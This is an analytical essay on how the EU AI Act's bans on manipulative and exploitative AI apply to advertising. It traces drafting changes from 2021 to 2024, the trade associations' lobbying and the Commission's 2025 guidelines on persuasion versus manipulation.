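# The advertising industry and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI

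## Why a ban on manipulative AI concerned advertisers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses. The first two are using AI to manipulate or deceive people and using it to exploit their vulnerabilities, where this causes significant harm. Advertising exists to influence people, and the companies that buy, sell and place it use AI at nearly every stage. So while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, between 2021 and 2024, the industry's trade associations wanted assurance that ordinary personalised advertising would stay legal. Personalised advertising here means any advertising that a company selects or adapts for a person using data about them.

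The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes four levels in its online overview, *AI Act*. Most systems pose little or no risk and come with few or no duties. Some come with transparency duties, such as telling viewers that a realistic video is a deepfake. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can have a loan, are legal under strict conditions. The top level now covers nine practices that the EU considers unacceptable and bans. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026 under an amending EU law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

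Most advertising systems fall below the high-risk level, which is why the industry focused largely on the ban in Article 5. A company can keep using a high-risk system if it documents and tests it, but it has to stop using a system that falls under Article 5, whatever paperwork it completes and even if users consent. According to an independent reference guide to *Chapter II* of the Act, breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the law, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €700 million for a company with sales of €10 billion.

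The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses stimuli people cannot consciously perceive, or purposeful manipulation or deception, and so leads them into a decision they would not otherwise have made. The exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that takes advantage of a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour. According to the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, both bans apply only if someone suffers significant harm or is reasonably likely to. But a distorting effect is enough for both, even if nobody intended it. Both also bind the provider that puts the system on the market and the deployer that uses it, so a brand that runs its campaign on a platform's AI tool cannot assume that the bans bind only the platform.

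*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the threshold for the two bans as high, with some "highly subjective elements". The high threshold suggests that few adverts will meet it, but the subjective elements make it hard for advertisers to be sure which ones.

### Where AI enters an advertisement

When someone opens a news page with an empty advertising slot, the publisher's software offers the slot to an exchange, along with details of the page, the device and often the reader. Software acting for advertisers then has a fraction of a second to bid. The industry calls this real-time bidding and has used it since the early 2010s.

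To name a price, the software uses a model trained on the results of past adverts to estimate how likely this reader is to click or buy, given their browsing, their location, the time of day and any other data the advertiser has. Usually the estimate reflects an ordinary interest, as when someone who looked at hiking boots yesterday is more likely to buy them today. But the model is trained to predict clicks and purchases, whether they come from an interest or a weakness. If compulsive gamblers tend to click on betting offers late at night after a run of losses, the late hour and the losses will both raise the predicted click rate, even if nobody has written a rule about compulsive gamblers.

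In the simplest case, an advertiser that earns *v* from a sale, and whose model estimates the chance of a sale at *p*, can afford to pay up to *p* × *v* to show the advert once. A hypothetical lender that earns €80 on each loan can bid up to €0.40 for a reader with a 0.5% chance of borrowing, and up to €4 for a reader with a 5% chance. Suppose the second reader is more likely to borrow because they are behind on the rent. The lender will outbid a seller of hiking boots for that reader's attention on page after page. The bidding software concentrates loan adverts on the people least able to afford the loan, without itself persuading anyone, and the resulting harm can build up over time.

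Advertisers also choose audiences, or have AI choose for them. A campaign might aim at parents in one city, or at people whose data resemble those of existing customers. This step comes closest to the exploitation ban, because it can select people by age, disability or poverty, either directly or through criteria that look harmless. The Future of Privacy Forum cites an example from the Commission's later guidelines, in which an algorithm aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. The problem there is the combination of the postcode and the product. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises hearing aids to people over seventy is using their age without exploiting it.

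For some years, systems have also assembled the adverts themselves from stocks of headlines, images and buttons, to suit each viewing context. Generative AI can now write the headlines and create the images too. Advertisers test many versions and keep the ones that perform well. The manipulation ban is the more natural fit here. A version with a false countdown clock, an invented customer review or a cloned voice may well outperform an honest one. A system that optimises only for clicks will keep that version unless someone adds a constraint, because it counts clicks on misleading and clear headlines equally.

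An overly persuasive advert usually leads to an unnecessary purchase, which falls far short of significant harm. The plausible cases of such harm mostly involve credit, gambling, health products and scams. But responsibility for any one advert is divided among a publisher, an exchange, a data supplier, an agency and a brand, and harm can result without any of them intending it. For these companies, a ban that can apply because of an advert's effect is harder to plan around than one that requires bad intentions.

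### The test borrowed from consumer law

Both bans rely on the idea of material distortion, which comes from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling to consumers. Under the UCPD, a trader materially distorts consumers' behaviour when its selling methods appreciably impair their "ability to make an informed decision" and so lead them to make a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have made. A transactional decision is one about whether, how and on what terms to buy something, pay for it, keep it or exercise a contractual right over it. The definition remains in the version of the directive that the European Union (2026) consolidated in September.

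An advertiser can meet the second half of that definition without doing anything wrong, because every advert that works causes somebody to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. The test therefore depends on whether the advert impairs the consumer's judgement. A discount and a false claim that only two rooms are left both change what people buy, but only the false claim impairs their judgement, by giving them wrong information. Recital 6 of the UCPD makes the same distinction. Accepted practices such as product placement, brand differentiation and incentives may influence behaviour, as long as they do not impair the consumer's ability to decide.

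The UCPD judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts use judgement rather than statistics to determine how that consumer would typically react. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the court considers the average member of that group. It does the same if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. When deciding whether selling was aggressive, a court must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

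The average-consumer standard suits a billboard better than a personalised message. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the standard may be of little help where an AI system writes messages to manipulate one individual. The system has selected someone who will be swayed by a message that an average consumer might ignore.

The AI Act is also broader than the UCPD in one way and narrower in another. It covers decisions of any kind, while the UCPD covers only decisions about products, but it requires significant harm, which the UCPD does not. A misleading advert for cheap headphones can therefore break consumer law while falling well short of either ban. An industry lawyer could conclude that the bans add little for advertising except legal uncertainty, since the worst practices were already illegal. One reply is that a company that already obeys consumer law has little to fear from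 a ban with a higher threshold. I think this is mostly right for ordinary adverts but less convincing for personalised ones, because nobody can say with much confidence how the UCPD's test applies to them.

### How an EU law is made, and what a recital can do

The Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure* explains that the Commission proposes a law, which the Council and the European Parliament can then adopt. Ministers from the national governments sit in the Council, while Parliament is directly elected. Each examines the proposal and may amend it, but according to the European Parliament, both must approve an identical text for it to become law.

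In practice, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle that text in closed meetings known as trilogues. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading, the earliest stage at which Parliament and the Council can agree, and it credits trilogues with much of that speed. But trilogues also make the process harder for outsiders to follow. Anyone can see that a sentence was added by comparing the published positions with the final law, but it is much harder to find out who asked for it.

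The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament and the Council formally approved the text in the spring of 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. The articles that follow contain the rules. A court can use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, but not to override a clear one. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Case C-162/97* (1998) that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and gives no ground for departing from the law's provisions.

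The AI Act's reassurance to advertisers is in Recital 29, which states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Advertisers can cite it when the meaning of "manipulative" is in dispute, but a recital cannot exempt an advert that meets every condition of the ban in Article 5.

### Who represents the industry

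IAB Europe is the European association for digital advertising. On its *About Us* page, it describes its mission as leading "political representation" for the industry and promoting common standards. Its members are companies and national Interactive Advertising Bureaus. Its profile on disinfocode.eu, a site for signatories of the EU's code on disinformation, lists 25 national associations with more than 5,000 members between them. The board includes people from Microsoft Advertising, the media-buying group GroupM and the publisher Axel Springer, so sellers of advertising space sit beside buyers and technology suppliers. IAB Europe is generally cautious about new legislation. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) summarised a paper in which it urged policymakers to implement existing rules on digital advertising before considering more.

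FEDMA, the Federation of European Data and Marketing, represents businesses that use personal data to reach customers by post, by telephone and online. FEDMA's *About Us* says its members include national associations and companies "that have an interest in influencing EU legislation". A membership leaflet from FEDMA (2024) mentions data brokers, consultancies, digital advertisers and postal operators, the businesses with the most at stake in how audiences are chosen.

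The brands that pay for adverts have their own body, the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA). WFA's *Bringing together the world's biggest marketers and markets* gives its membership as more than 150 of the largest brands and over 60 national advertiser associations.

The Advertising Information Group (AIG) is a smaller body run jointly by the British, German and Austrian advertising associations. In *Advertising Information Group* (2025), the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKÖ) calls it the advertising industry's European lobbying platform. The subjects it coordinates on include AI, data rules and digital fairness, according to the Advertising Association's *EU policy and engagement*.

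The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA) coordinates the national bodies that enforce the industry's own codes of conduct. EASA's press release *Gen AI disclosure* (2026) puts the number of these bodies at 28, and its members also include 14 industry organisations. EASA states that it is not a trade association and does not advocate for commercial interests, except where advocacy is necessary to explain, preserve or improve self-regulation. That exception is fairly broad. In the same press release, EASA reports that it pressed the Commission's AI Office for "advertising-specific solutions" on the labelling of deepfakes.

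These memberships overlap. FEDMA and the AIG both belong to EASA. The French association Alliance Digitale has a seat on FEDMA's board, and IAB Europe's *European Policy in Digital Advertising* shows that it has also supplied the chair of IAB Europe's policy committee. So similar wording from two associations is weak evidence that each arrived at it independently. A demand from FEDMA or the AIG is also IAB Europe's only if IAB Europe signed it.

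## How the wording changed and what the associations asked for

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained both bans, but few advertisers could have broken them as worded. They applied only to companies that set out to distort behaviour, and only where the harm was physical or psychological. The manipulation ban covered only techniques that work below a person's awareness. By 2024 the negotiators had widened the bans on all three points, but had also raised the amount of harm a practice must cause to be prohibited.

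### Four versions of the two bans

The European Parliament (2024) published the Commission's original wording next to the amendments Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The Council of the European Union set out its position in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November 2022, which ministers approved on 6 December.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
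|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (manipulation ban) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament |
| Intention or effect (both bans) | Intention to distort behaviour | Either | Either | Either |
| Whose behaviour (manipulation ban) | A person's | A person's | A person's or a group's | A person's or a group's |
| Who is vulnerable (exploitation ban) | A specific group | A specific group | A person or a specific group | A person or a specific group |
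| Listed vulnerabilities | Age; physical or mental disability | Age; disability; specific social or economic situation | Open list, including personality traits | Same as Council |
| Harm (both bans) | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant, of any kind | Significant, of any kind |

The usual example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Advertisers mostly want people to notice their adverts, so the Commission's ban on subliminal techniques hardly affected them. The Council kept "subliminal" in the article but broadened it in Recital 16 (later Recital 29) to include techniques that people cannot control or resist even when they are aware of them, with virtual reality as one example. That is an odd meaning of "subliminal", and a recital cannot extend an article beyond what its words allow. Parliament put the broader idea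 into the article by adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which the final Act kept. The ban can now cover an advert that people consciously see, such as one with a false countdown clock.

It is unclear how much the word "purposefully" narrows the ban. If software learns by trial and error that a false claim of scarcity sells more hotel rooms, the advertiser could argue that nobody chose to deceive anyone, so the deception was not purposeful. A regulator could answer that the same sentence covers effects as well as objectives.

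Under the Commission's wording, a regulator would have had to show that a company used the system in order to distort behaviour. The Council began to move away from this requirement early on. Recital 16 of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft that Slovenia circulated on 29 November 2021 while chairing the Council's work, already covered systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. This may be the most important change for advertising, because bidding software optimises for clicks and purchases without anyone having to decide how it gets them.

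The Slovenian draft also contained a limit that remained in the final Act. Under it, nobody should presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. Because this limit concerns only intention, it gives less help to an advertiser whose system has a distorting effect. The ban can also apply even if the company did not intend the harm.

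Parliament also wrote the consumer-law test of material distortion into the manipulation ban, which meant that a person's judgement had to be appreciably impaired. The Commission and the Council had not explained "materially distort" in the article. The change gave advertisers some certainty, since their lawyers had worked with a similar test under the UCPD for well over a decade. The final exploitation ban uses the same phrase without the explanation, so a court would have to decide whether the same test applies there.

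The Act's final wording extends the exploitation ban to protect single persons, which suits the way personalised advertising works. Bidding software picks out individuals, sometimes by a combination of traits that nobody would recognise as a group. Under the Commission's wording, a lender that targeted one heavily indebted reader could have argued that it had not targeted "a specific group", a defence the final wording removes.

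The negotiators broadened the kinds of harm that count but raised the amount required. Suppose an AI system manipulates someone into a loan that leaves them €5,000 in debt. Under the Commission's 2021 text, a regulator would have needed to show that the debt damaged somebody's physical or mental health. The Council kept that restriction and, in a recital, left economic harm to the UCPD. Parliament replaced the restriction with "significant harm" and, in an amendment to another recital, listed economic harm among the damage AI can do. Under the final Act, the debt itself can count if it is significant, and Recital 29 expressly mentions financial interests. A brief spell of anxiety after a manipulative advert could arguably have met the Commission's test, which had no minimum, but it would not meet the final one. The final wording also requires harm that has not yet happened to be "reasonably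 likely", a phrase from the Council that gives companies some protection against far-fetched predictions.

Parliament's Recital 16 includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", a phrase the Slovenian draft had used a year and a half earlier. The words do not appear in Article 5 in any of the four versions, but they survive in Recital 29. A regulator could use them to argue that a long campaign caused significant harm even though no single advert in it did.

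### Amendments that would have reached targeted advertising

The Commission listed only age and disability as vulnerabilities. The Slovenian draft added people's social or economic situation, and by late 2022 the Council had narrowed this to a "specific" situation that makes exploitation more likely. The Council gave people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The ban might therefore cover a lender that aims harmful loans at the very poor, but a lender has a better defence if the people it targets are only short of money before payday.

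Parliament wanted to go much further and also protect people on account of "known or predicted personality traits". It introduced its list with the word "including", so unlisted vulnerabilities could count too. A betting company, for example, can use a model to predict which readers are impulsive and then bid more to reach them. Under Parliament's wording, that predicted trait could have been enough of a vulnerability for the exploitation ban to apply, if the company's adverts distorted behaviour and significant harm was likely.

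The final Act dropped Parliament's reference to personality traits and returned to the Council's closed list. An honest betting advert aimed at impulsive people now falls outside the exploitation ban unless the company also exploits their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It also falls outside the manipulation ban, because choosing a susceptible audience is not by itself a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Vagueness alone does not explain why the negotiators removed "personality traits", even if the phrase might cover every audience an advertiser has ever chosen. They accepted a similar phrase in the separate ban on social scoring, which concerns rating people by their behaviour or character and had referred to known or predicted personality characteristics since 2021.

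Two MEPs, Brando Benifei of the consumer protection committee and Dragos Tudorache of the civil liberties committee, led the work on Parliament's position, which contained other changes that would have affected advertisers. One would have banned systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected attributes, and the accompanying recital included gender among them. This would probably have outlawed shop screens that guess a passer-by's sex from their face to choose an advert. The final ban is narrower, covering inferences about matters such as race, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

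Parliament also wanted to add to the list of high-risk systems. FEDMA's comparison of the three institutions' texts includes two of these additions. The negotiators dropped the first, which covered the systems that the largest social media platforms use to recommend users' posts. The second became law and covers AI intended to influence how people vote, which can include the targeting of political adverts. All three institutions had already agreed to treat the targeting of job adverts as high-risk.

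Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had been more cautious. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), for which the German MEP Axel Voss was responsible, proposed a new recital under which the Act's transparency requirements would help counter "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into choices such as agreeing to tracking. The committee's amendment to Recital 16 concerned scientific research and did not mention advertising. Neither Article 5 nor Recital 29 of the final Act uses the term "dark patterns".

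### What the AIG and FEDMA wanted

The Advertising Information Group (AIG) met on 23 June 2022 and discussed proposals to restrict targeted advertising through the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to its *AIG Newsletter 27 June 2022*. Members considered what "collective actions" they could take. National ambassadors and a parliamentary committee had endorsed the agreed text of the DSA the week before, so the AI Act was probably more open to change.

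In July, the Advertising Information Group again discussed amendments to the AI Act, along with amendments to a proposed law on political advertising. According to the *AIG Newsletter 25 July 2022*, the group saw both as attempts to restrict the use of personal data in online advertising. Neither newsletter mentions Article 5 or identifies the amendments, so the group might have been worried about the bans, the high-risk list or both. The newsletters do show that the associations saw the Act as a threat to targeting while Parliament and the Council were still working on their positions.

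FEDMA compiled its comparison for the trilogues in 2023, after Parliament had voted, and added its own comments and recommendations. It wanted Article 5(1)(a) worded so that nobody could read it as treating legitimate AI-powered marketing as subliminal, deceptive or manipulative. It took Parliament's addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to refer to dark patterns, although Parliament had not used that term in the article.

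FEDMA's recommendation refers to "subliminal, deceptive or manipulative techniques beyond a person's consciousness". In Parliament's text, only subliminal techniques have to work beyond a person's consciousness. FEDMA's wording may just be loose drafting, but if the negotiators had adopted it word for word, a deceptive advert that people consciously read might have escaped the ban.

There is a reasonable case for what FEDMA wanted, because a company that risks the Act's highest fines may give up lawful advertising if it cannot tell where the ban begins. But the word "legitimate" is a problem, since nobody had proposed to ban legitimate marketing and the dispute was about which AI-driven practices deserve that description. An exemption in the article would have let companies argue that a practice was legitimate even where it met every other condition of the ban. The final article contains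 no such exemption.

FEDMA also wanted a narrow definition of AI and no high-risk classification for marketing systems, and it worried that developers of large AI models would pass their compliance costs on to marketers. The final Act leaves most marketing outside the high-risk category, but FEDMA was largely defending what the earlier texts already provided. As it noted, the institutions had classed only job advertising as high-risk.

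Only FEDMA's name is on the comparison. Neither the comparison nor the AIG's two newsletters mention IAB Europe, so they are not evidence of what IAB Europe wanted.

### Where the advertising sentence came from

FEDMA credited Parliament with the sentence in Recital 16 that protects lawful advertising, but the Council's Recital 16 ends with a very similar reassurance to business. FEDMA's comparison table omits the Council's version because FEDMA mistakenly printed the Council's Recital 5a, on how the Act relates to other EU laws, next to Parliament's Recital 16.

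The Council wrote its sentence before Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. The sentence is missing from the Slovenian draft of November 2021 but appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a draft of 19 October by the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. The Czech cover note does not list Recital 16 among the recitals changed since the previous draft, so the sentence probably dates from September 2022 or earlier.

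The Council's version protects "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with the applicable law, but does not mention advertising. Parliament's version protects "lawful commercial practices, for example in the field of advertising". Recital 29 of the final Act keeps almost all of the Council's sentence and adds Parliament's example.

The Council's sentence mentions advertising by name but otherwise gives advertisers less than Parliament's version did. Parliament's version required compliance with Union law, whereas "applicable law" also includes national rules, such as a country's restrictions on gambling adverts. Parliament's reassurance covered the prohibition in general, but the final wording refers only to "harmful manipulative" practices, so an advertiser accused of exploiting someone's poverty will find it harder to rely on. A new technique may also fail to qualify as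 "common". And because the AI Act is itself part of the applicable law, the sentence does not protect an advert that breaches Article 5. It still makes the fairly modest point that an advert is not manipulative merely because it is an advert and a company used AI to make or place it.

### Whether lobbying produced the sentence

FEDMA's trilogue paper cannot have prompted either version, because it comments on positions the Council and Parliament had already adopted. At most it could have helped to keep the sentence in the final Act, but FEDMA did not ask for that. Its recommendation beside Recital 16 is about the definition of AI and repeats the next entry word for word, apparently through a copying error. Several entries end with the question "Which text do you support?" and a choice of institutions, as a questionnaire for members might. Nothing in the document shows who received it.

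The AIG's meetings fit the dates better, because they took place between the Slovenian draft, which lacked the sentence, and the Czech draft, which had it. The June newsletter also included a promise of continued contact with European policymakers. But this timing is weak evidence, because dozens of other organisations were following the same law. The newsletters also record no request for such a sentence.

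Governments and the country holding the presidency controlled the drafting in the Council. Eighteen member states sent written comments before the Slovenian draft, and the Czech government later relied on further comments and direct contacts with other capitals. A ministry could easily have passed on a request from its national advertising association, or it could have borrowed the idea from the UCPD, which already accepted ordinary commercial influence. The drafters may also have had a more general motive, to protect ordinary activities that a broad ban on manipulation might seem to threaten. In the same period, the Council added a reassurance to the same recital that the bans would not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy. The Council's sentence also doesn't mention advertising, as it probably would have if advertisers had dictated it.

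Parliament's example is better evidence of the industry's influence. It names advertising out of all the possible commercial practices, and the trade associations had an obvious reason to suggest it. But MEPs who wanted a strict ban also had a reason to include it, since a reassurance in a recital conceded little and might soften opposition to a broader article. Similar wording doesn't show which explanation is right, because "lawful" and "legitimate" are stock terms in consumer law. A submission containing the phrase, sent to an MEP who then proposed it, would be much stronger evidence.

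The rest of Article 5 does not look as if a dominant advertising lobby shaped it, since the bans came to cover unintended effects, visible deception and financial harm while the associations were following the negotiations. The removal of personality traits from the exploitation ban probably helped advertisers more than any other change. FEDMA's paper has no entry for that ban and makes no request about personality traits, though the phrase appears in the version of Recital 16 it reprinted.

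## How the 2025 guidelines separate persuasion from manipulation

The Act does not define several words that matter to advertisers, including "subliminal" and "manipulative". But it requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the bans, so in late 2024 the Commission's AI Office asked companies, associations and the public which parts needed explaining.

### Who answered, and what FEDMA wanted

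The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the 383 responses under contract to the Commission. According to its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), industry organisations, AI providers and companies that use AI made up 47.2% of respondents, while ordinary citizens made up 5.74% (22 people). CEPS called the sample skewed and warned that it under-represented the public. Many respondents found "manipulation" and "significant harm" ambiguous, particularly in marketing. Only 21% said they knew of an AI system that met every condition of the exploitation ban.

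CEPS names only some of the respondents, so its report does not show whether IAB Europe responded. Microsoft, which is represented on IAB Europe's board, did respond.

In its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines*, FEDMA asked whether "subliminal" includes subtle nudges such as personalised content, and it wanted an explicit line between persuasion and manipulation. It also wanted the bans to require intent or gross negligence, so that a company acting in good faith would not break the law by unintentionally harming one person. The document labels each answer "draft feedback", so the version FEDMA sent may differ.

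The Commission gave its answers in February 2025, in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or the Guidelines.

| FEDMA's request | What the Commission wrote | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Define "subliminal" | A broad description with examples | 64–66 |
| Separate persuasion from manipulation | A section on lawful persuasion | 127–133 |
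| Require intent or gross negligence | Neither is necessary, but precautions and foreseeability count | 67, 69, 83, 94 |
| Do not base the test on one individual | Start with the average member of the group, but consider individuals where necessary | 81 |
| Set a very high threshold of harm | Harm must be significant and at least reasonably likely | 91–94 |
| Define vulnerability as in the UCPD | Only age, disability and specific socio-economic situation count | 102–103 |
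| Leave lawful data-driven marketing outside the bans | Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", but has no exemption | 133 |
| Do not ban adverts for practices that are legal as high-risk | No such exception | 37 |

FEDMA's request to copy the UCPD's definition of vulnerability could have backfired, because the UCPD protects credulous people and the exploitation ban does not. Copying the definition would have widened the ban in that respect, but it would also have dropped poverty from the ban's list of vulnerabilities and protected companies that could not reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability.

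### Which techniques count

Paragraph 60 of the Guidelines sets four conditions for the manipulation ban: the supply or use of an AI system; a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; material distortion; and actual or likely significant harm. Paragraph 61 adds that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The exploitation ban has the same structure, with the exploitation of a vulnerability in place of the technique. An advert falls under either ban only if it meets every condition of that ban.

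The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Its examples in paragraph 65 include hidden images and sounds, but also "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Read literally, that could describe an advert with a large photograph promoting a cheap flight above small print about baggage fees. The ban's other conditions would still exclude most such adverts, but FEDMA did not get a precise definition.

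In September 2023, Rune Nyrup, Sebastian Deterding and other scholars called for a practical definition of subliminal techniques in an article for Euractiv. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots that cites the article, argues that it would be hard to prove that a chatbot used such techniques, because users know they are having a text conversation. It adds that researchers still doubt whether the techniques work at all. The Commission's description can also cover things that people see without recognising how they work. Authorities will rarely need to settle the dispute, since any one of the three kinds of technique is enough.

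In paragraph 67, the Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. One of its examples is an AI system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or weaknesses, to the point of causing significant harm. Under paragraph 125, exploiting a weakness that is not on the exploitation ban's list can still fall under the manipulation ban if the practice is purposefully manipulative. This partly reopens the question of whether AI systems may exploit personality traits, which negotiators seemed to have settled when they dropped those traits from the exploitation ban.

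Advertisers can try to measure personality. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on defining the Act's terms, describes a standard model called OCEAN that scores people on five traits. One of them, conscientiousness, separates organised people from extravagant and careless ones. A betting company that only selects careless people as its audience seems to be outside both bans. But if its AI writes messages designed to exploit their carelessness, the manipulation ban could apply.

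A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A visible label on a deepfake or a chatbot reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission warns in a footnote that the ban may still apply to some labelled content. According to *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, the Act's labelling duties are additional to the ban, which is much narrower. IAB Europe's specific complaint about the Act, in its July 2025 white paper on AI, was also about labelling.

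### Intent to manipulate and intent to harm

Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether the manipulation ban requires intent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on misleading output from generative AI, takes the word "purposefully" to imply "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes from paragraphs 69 and 76 of the Guidelines that no human has to intend the deception.

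The Guidelines support DLA Piper's view. Paragraph 69 applies the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, whatever the provider intended. Paragraph 83 describes intent to distort behaviour as sufficient but not necessary. On this reading, an advertiser cannot defend itself by saying that its software learned to deceive people on its own.

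Under Recital 29, a company can breach the ban without intending to cause significant harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. Someone who deliberately designs a manipulative advert can therefore break the law even if they believe it is harmless.

A company with no bad intentions can still break the law by failing to guard against harm it should have expected. Paragraph 69 excuses incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and under paragraph 94 it matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. FEDMA wanted the ban to require at least gross negligence, but the resulting standard looks closer to ordinary negligence.

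### Distortion, harm and cause

The Commission draws on the UCPD to interpret material distortion. Paragraph 78 requires that the AI system substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, so minor influences do not count. Authorities should normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but paragraph 81 lets them consider a specific person where a system has tailored its manipulation so closely that the average is of little use. This addresses the main weakness of the average-consumer standard, in a way FEDMA had opposed.

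Distortion is easier to prove under the exploitation ban. Paragraph 113 gives the term the same meaning in both bans, with one exception. Under the exploitation ban, an authority does not have to show that the practice appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the person's vulnerability already reduces that ability.

The Commission sets no numerical threshold for significant harm. Paragraph 92 lists the factors to consider: the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Under paragraph 91, the effects on individuals must also be significant. An advert that tricks a million people out of €3 each would therefore probably fall outside the ban, despite the total loss of €3 million. One that costs a few pensioners their savings could fall within it.

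FEDMA wanted the bans to apply only to very significant harm that had already happened or was very likely. The Commission kept the Act's lower standard of "reasonably likely" and, in paragraph 115, recommended a precautionary approach where children or other vulnerable people are at risk.

A company is not responsible for harm caused by outside factors it could not foresee or control, such as a user's depression that began for unrelated reasons. Paragraph 95 encourages companies to be transparent, comply with other laws and follow industry standards. A company could therefore cite its compliance with the advertising industry's own codes as evidence that it took precautions.

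### What counts as lawful persuasion

The Commission calls influence "lawful persuasion" when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. According to paragraph 128, persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. FEDMA had proposed a similar distinction, taken from the advertising code of the International Chamber of Commerce, but defined manipulation as intentional.

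The Commission's concept of persuasion sets a demanding standard for an advert. It also involves explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works, and it should benefit both parties. Few banner adverts explain the bidding software that placed them. But falling short of this standard does not by itself make an advert illegal, because the bans apply only if all their conditions are met. Many ordinary adverts are probably neither lawful persuasion in the full sense nor prohibited manipulation.

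Paragraph 129 contrasts two uses of emotion recognition. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is using persuasion. One that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy is using manipulation. The technology could be identical in both cases, but the uses differ in whether people know about it and whether it works in their interests. Even the second company would break the ban only if significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

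Paragraph 133 gives advertisers the reassurance they wanted most, that adverts AI personalises to users' preferences are "not inherently manipulative". *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, also highlights this phrase. But the reassurance is nearly circular, because it holds only if the adverts avoid the techniques and the harmful exploitation that Article 5 prohibits.

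The Commission gave advertisers a new argument in paragraph 133, perhaps through loose paraphrasing. Its summary of Recital 29 covers deceptive and exploitative practices as well as manipulative ones. An advertiser accused of exploiting poverty can now cite that summary, although a court could reply that the recital is narrower.

### Three adverts put to the test

Suppose a shop uses browsing history to advertise running shoes to someone who looked at them last week. The advert contains nothing hidden or false, so it does not meet the condition on techniques. Paragraph 133 covers almost exactly this case. If the shop adds a false countdown clock, the advert becomes deceptive and may well distort the customer's decision. It still falls outside the ban, because buying an unnecessary €90 pair of shoes is not significant harm. Paragraph 134 leaves such adverts to other EU laws.

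Suppose a lender uses AI to predict who is in financial distress and shows those people a loan at 60% interest a year. The advert is accurate, so the exploitation ban is more relevant than the manipulation ban. Under paragraph 109, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as a specific socio-economic situation. It is less clear whether someone short of money only until payday qualifies, since the Commission looks for a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group.

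The lender cannot avoid the ban by using postcodes as a stand-in for poverty. It has more freedom to use broad variables that reveal little about hardship, such as the model of someone's phone or how often they travel (paragraph 111). The lender might argue that it only told its software to find likely borrowers and that the software picked out the distressed ones by itself. Under paragraph 110, accidental bias is not automatically exploitation. But that defence fails if the lender knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing to correct it.

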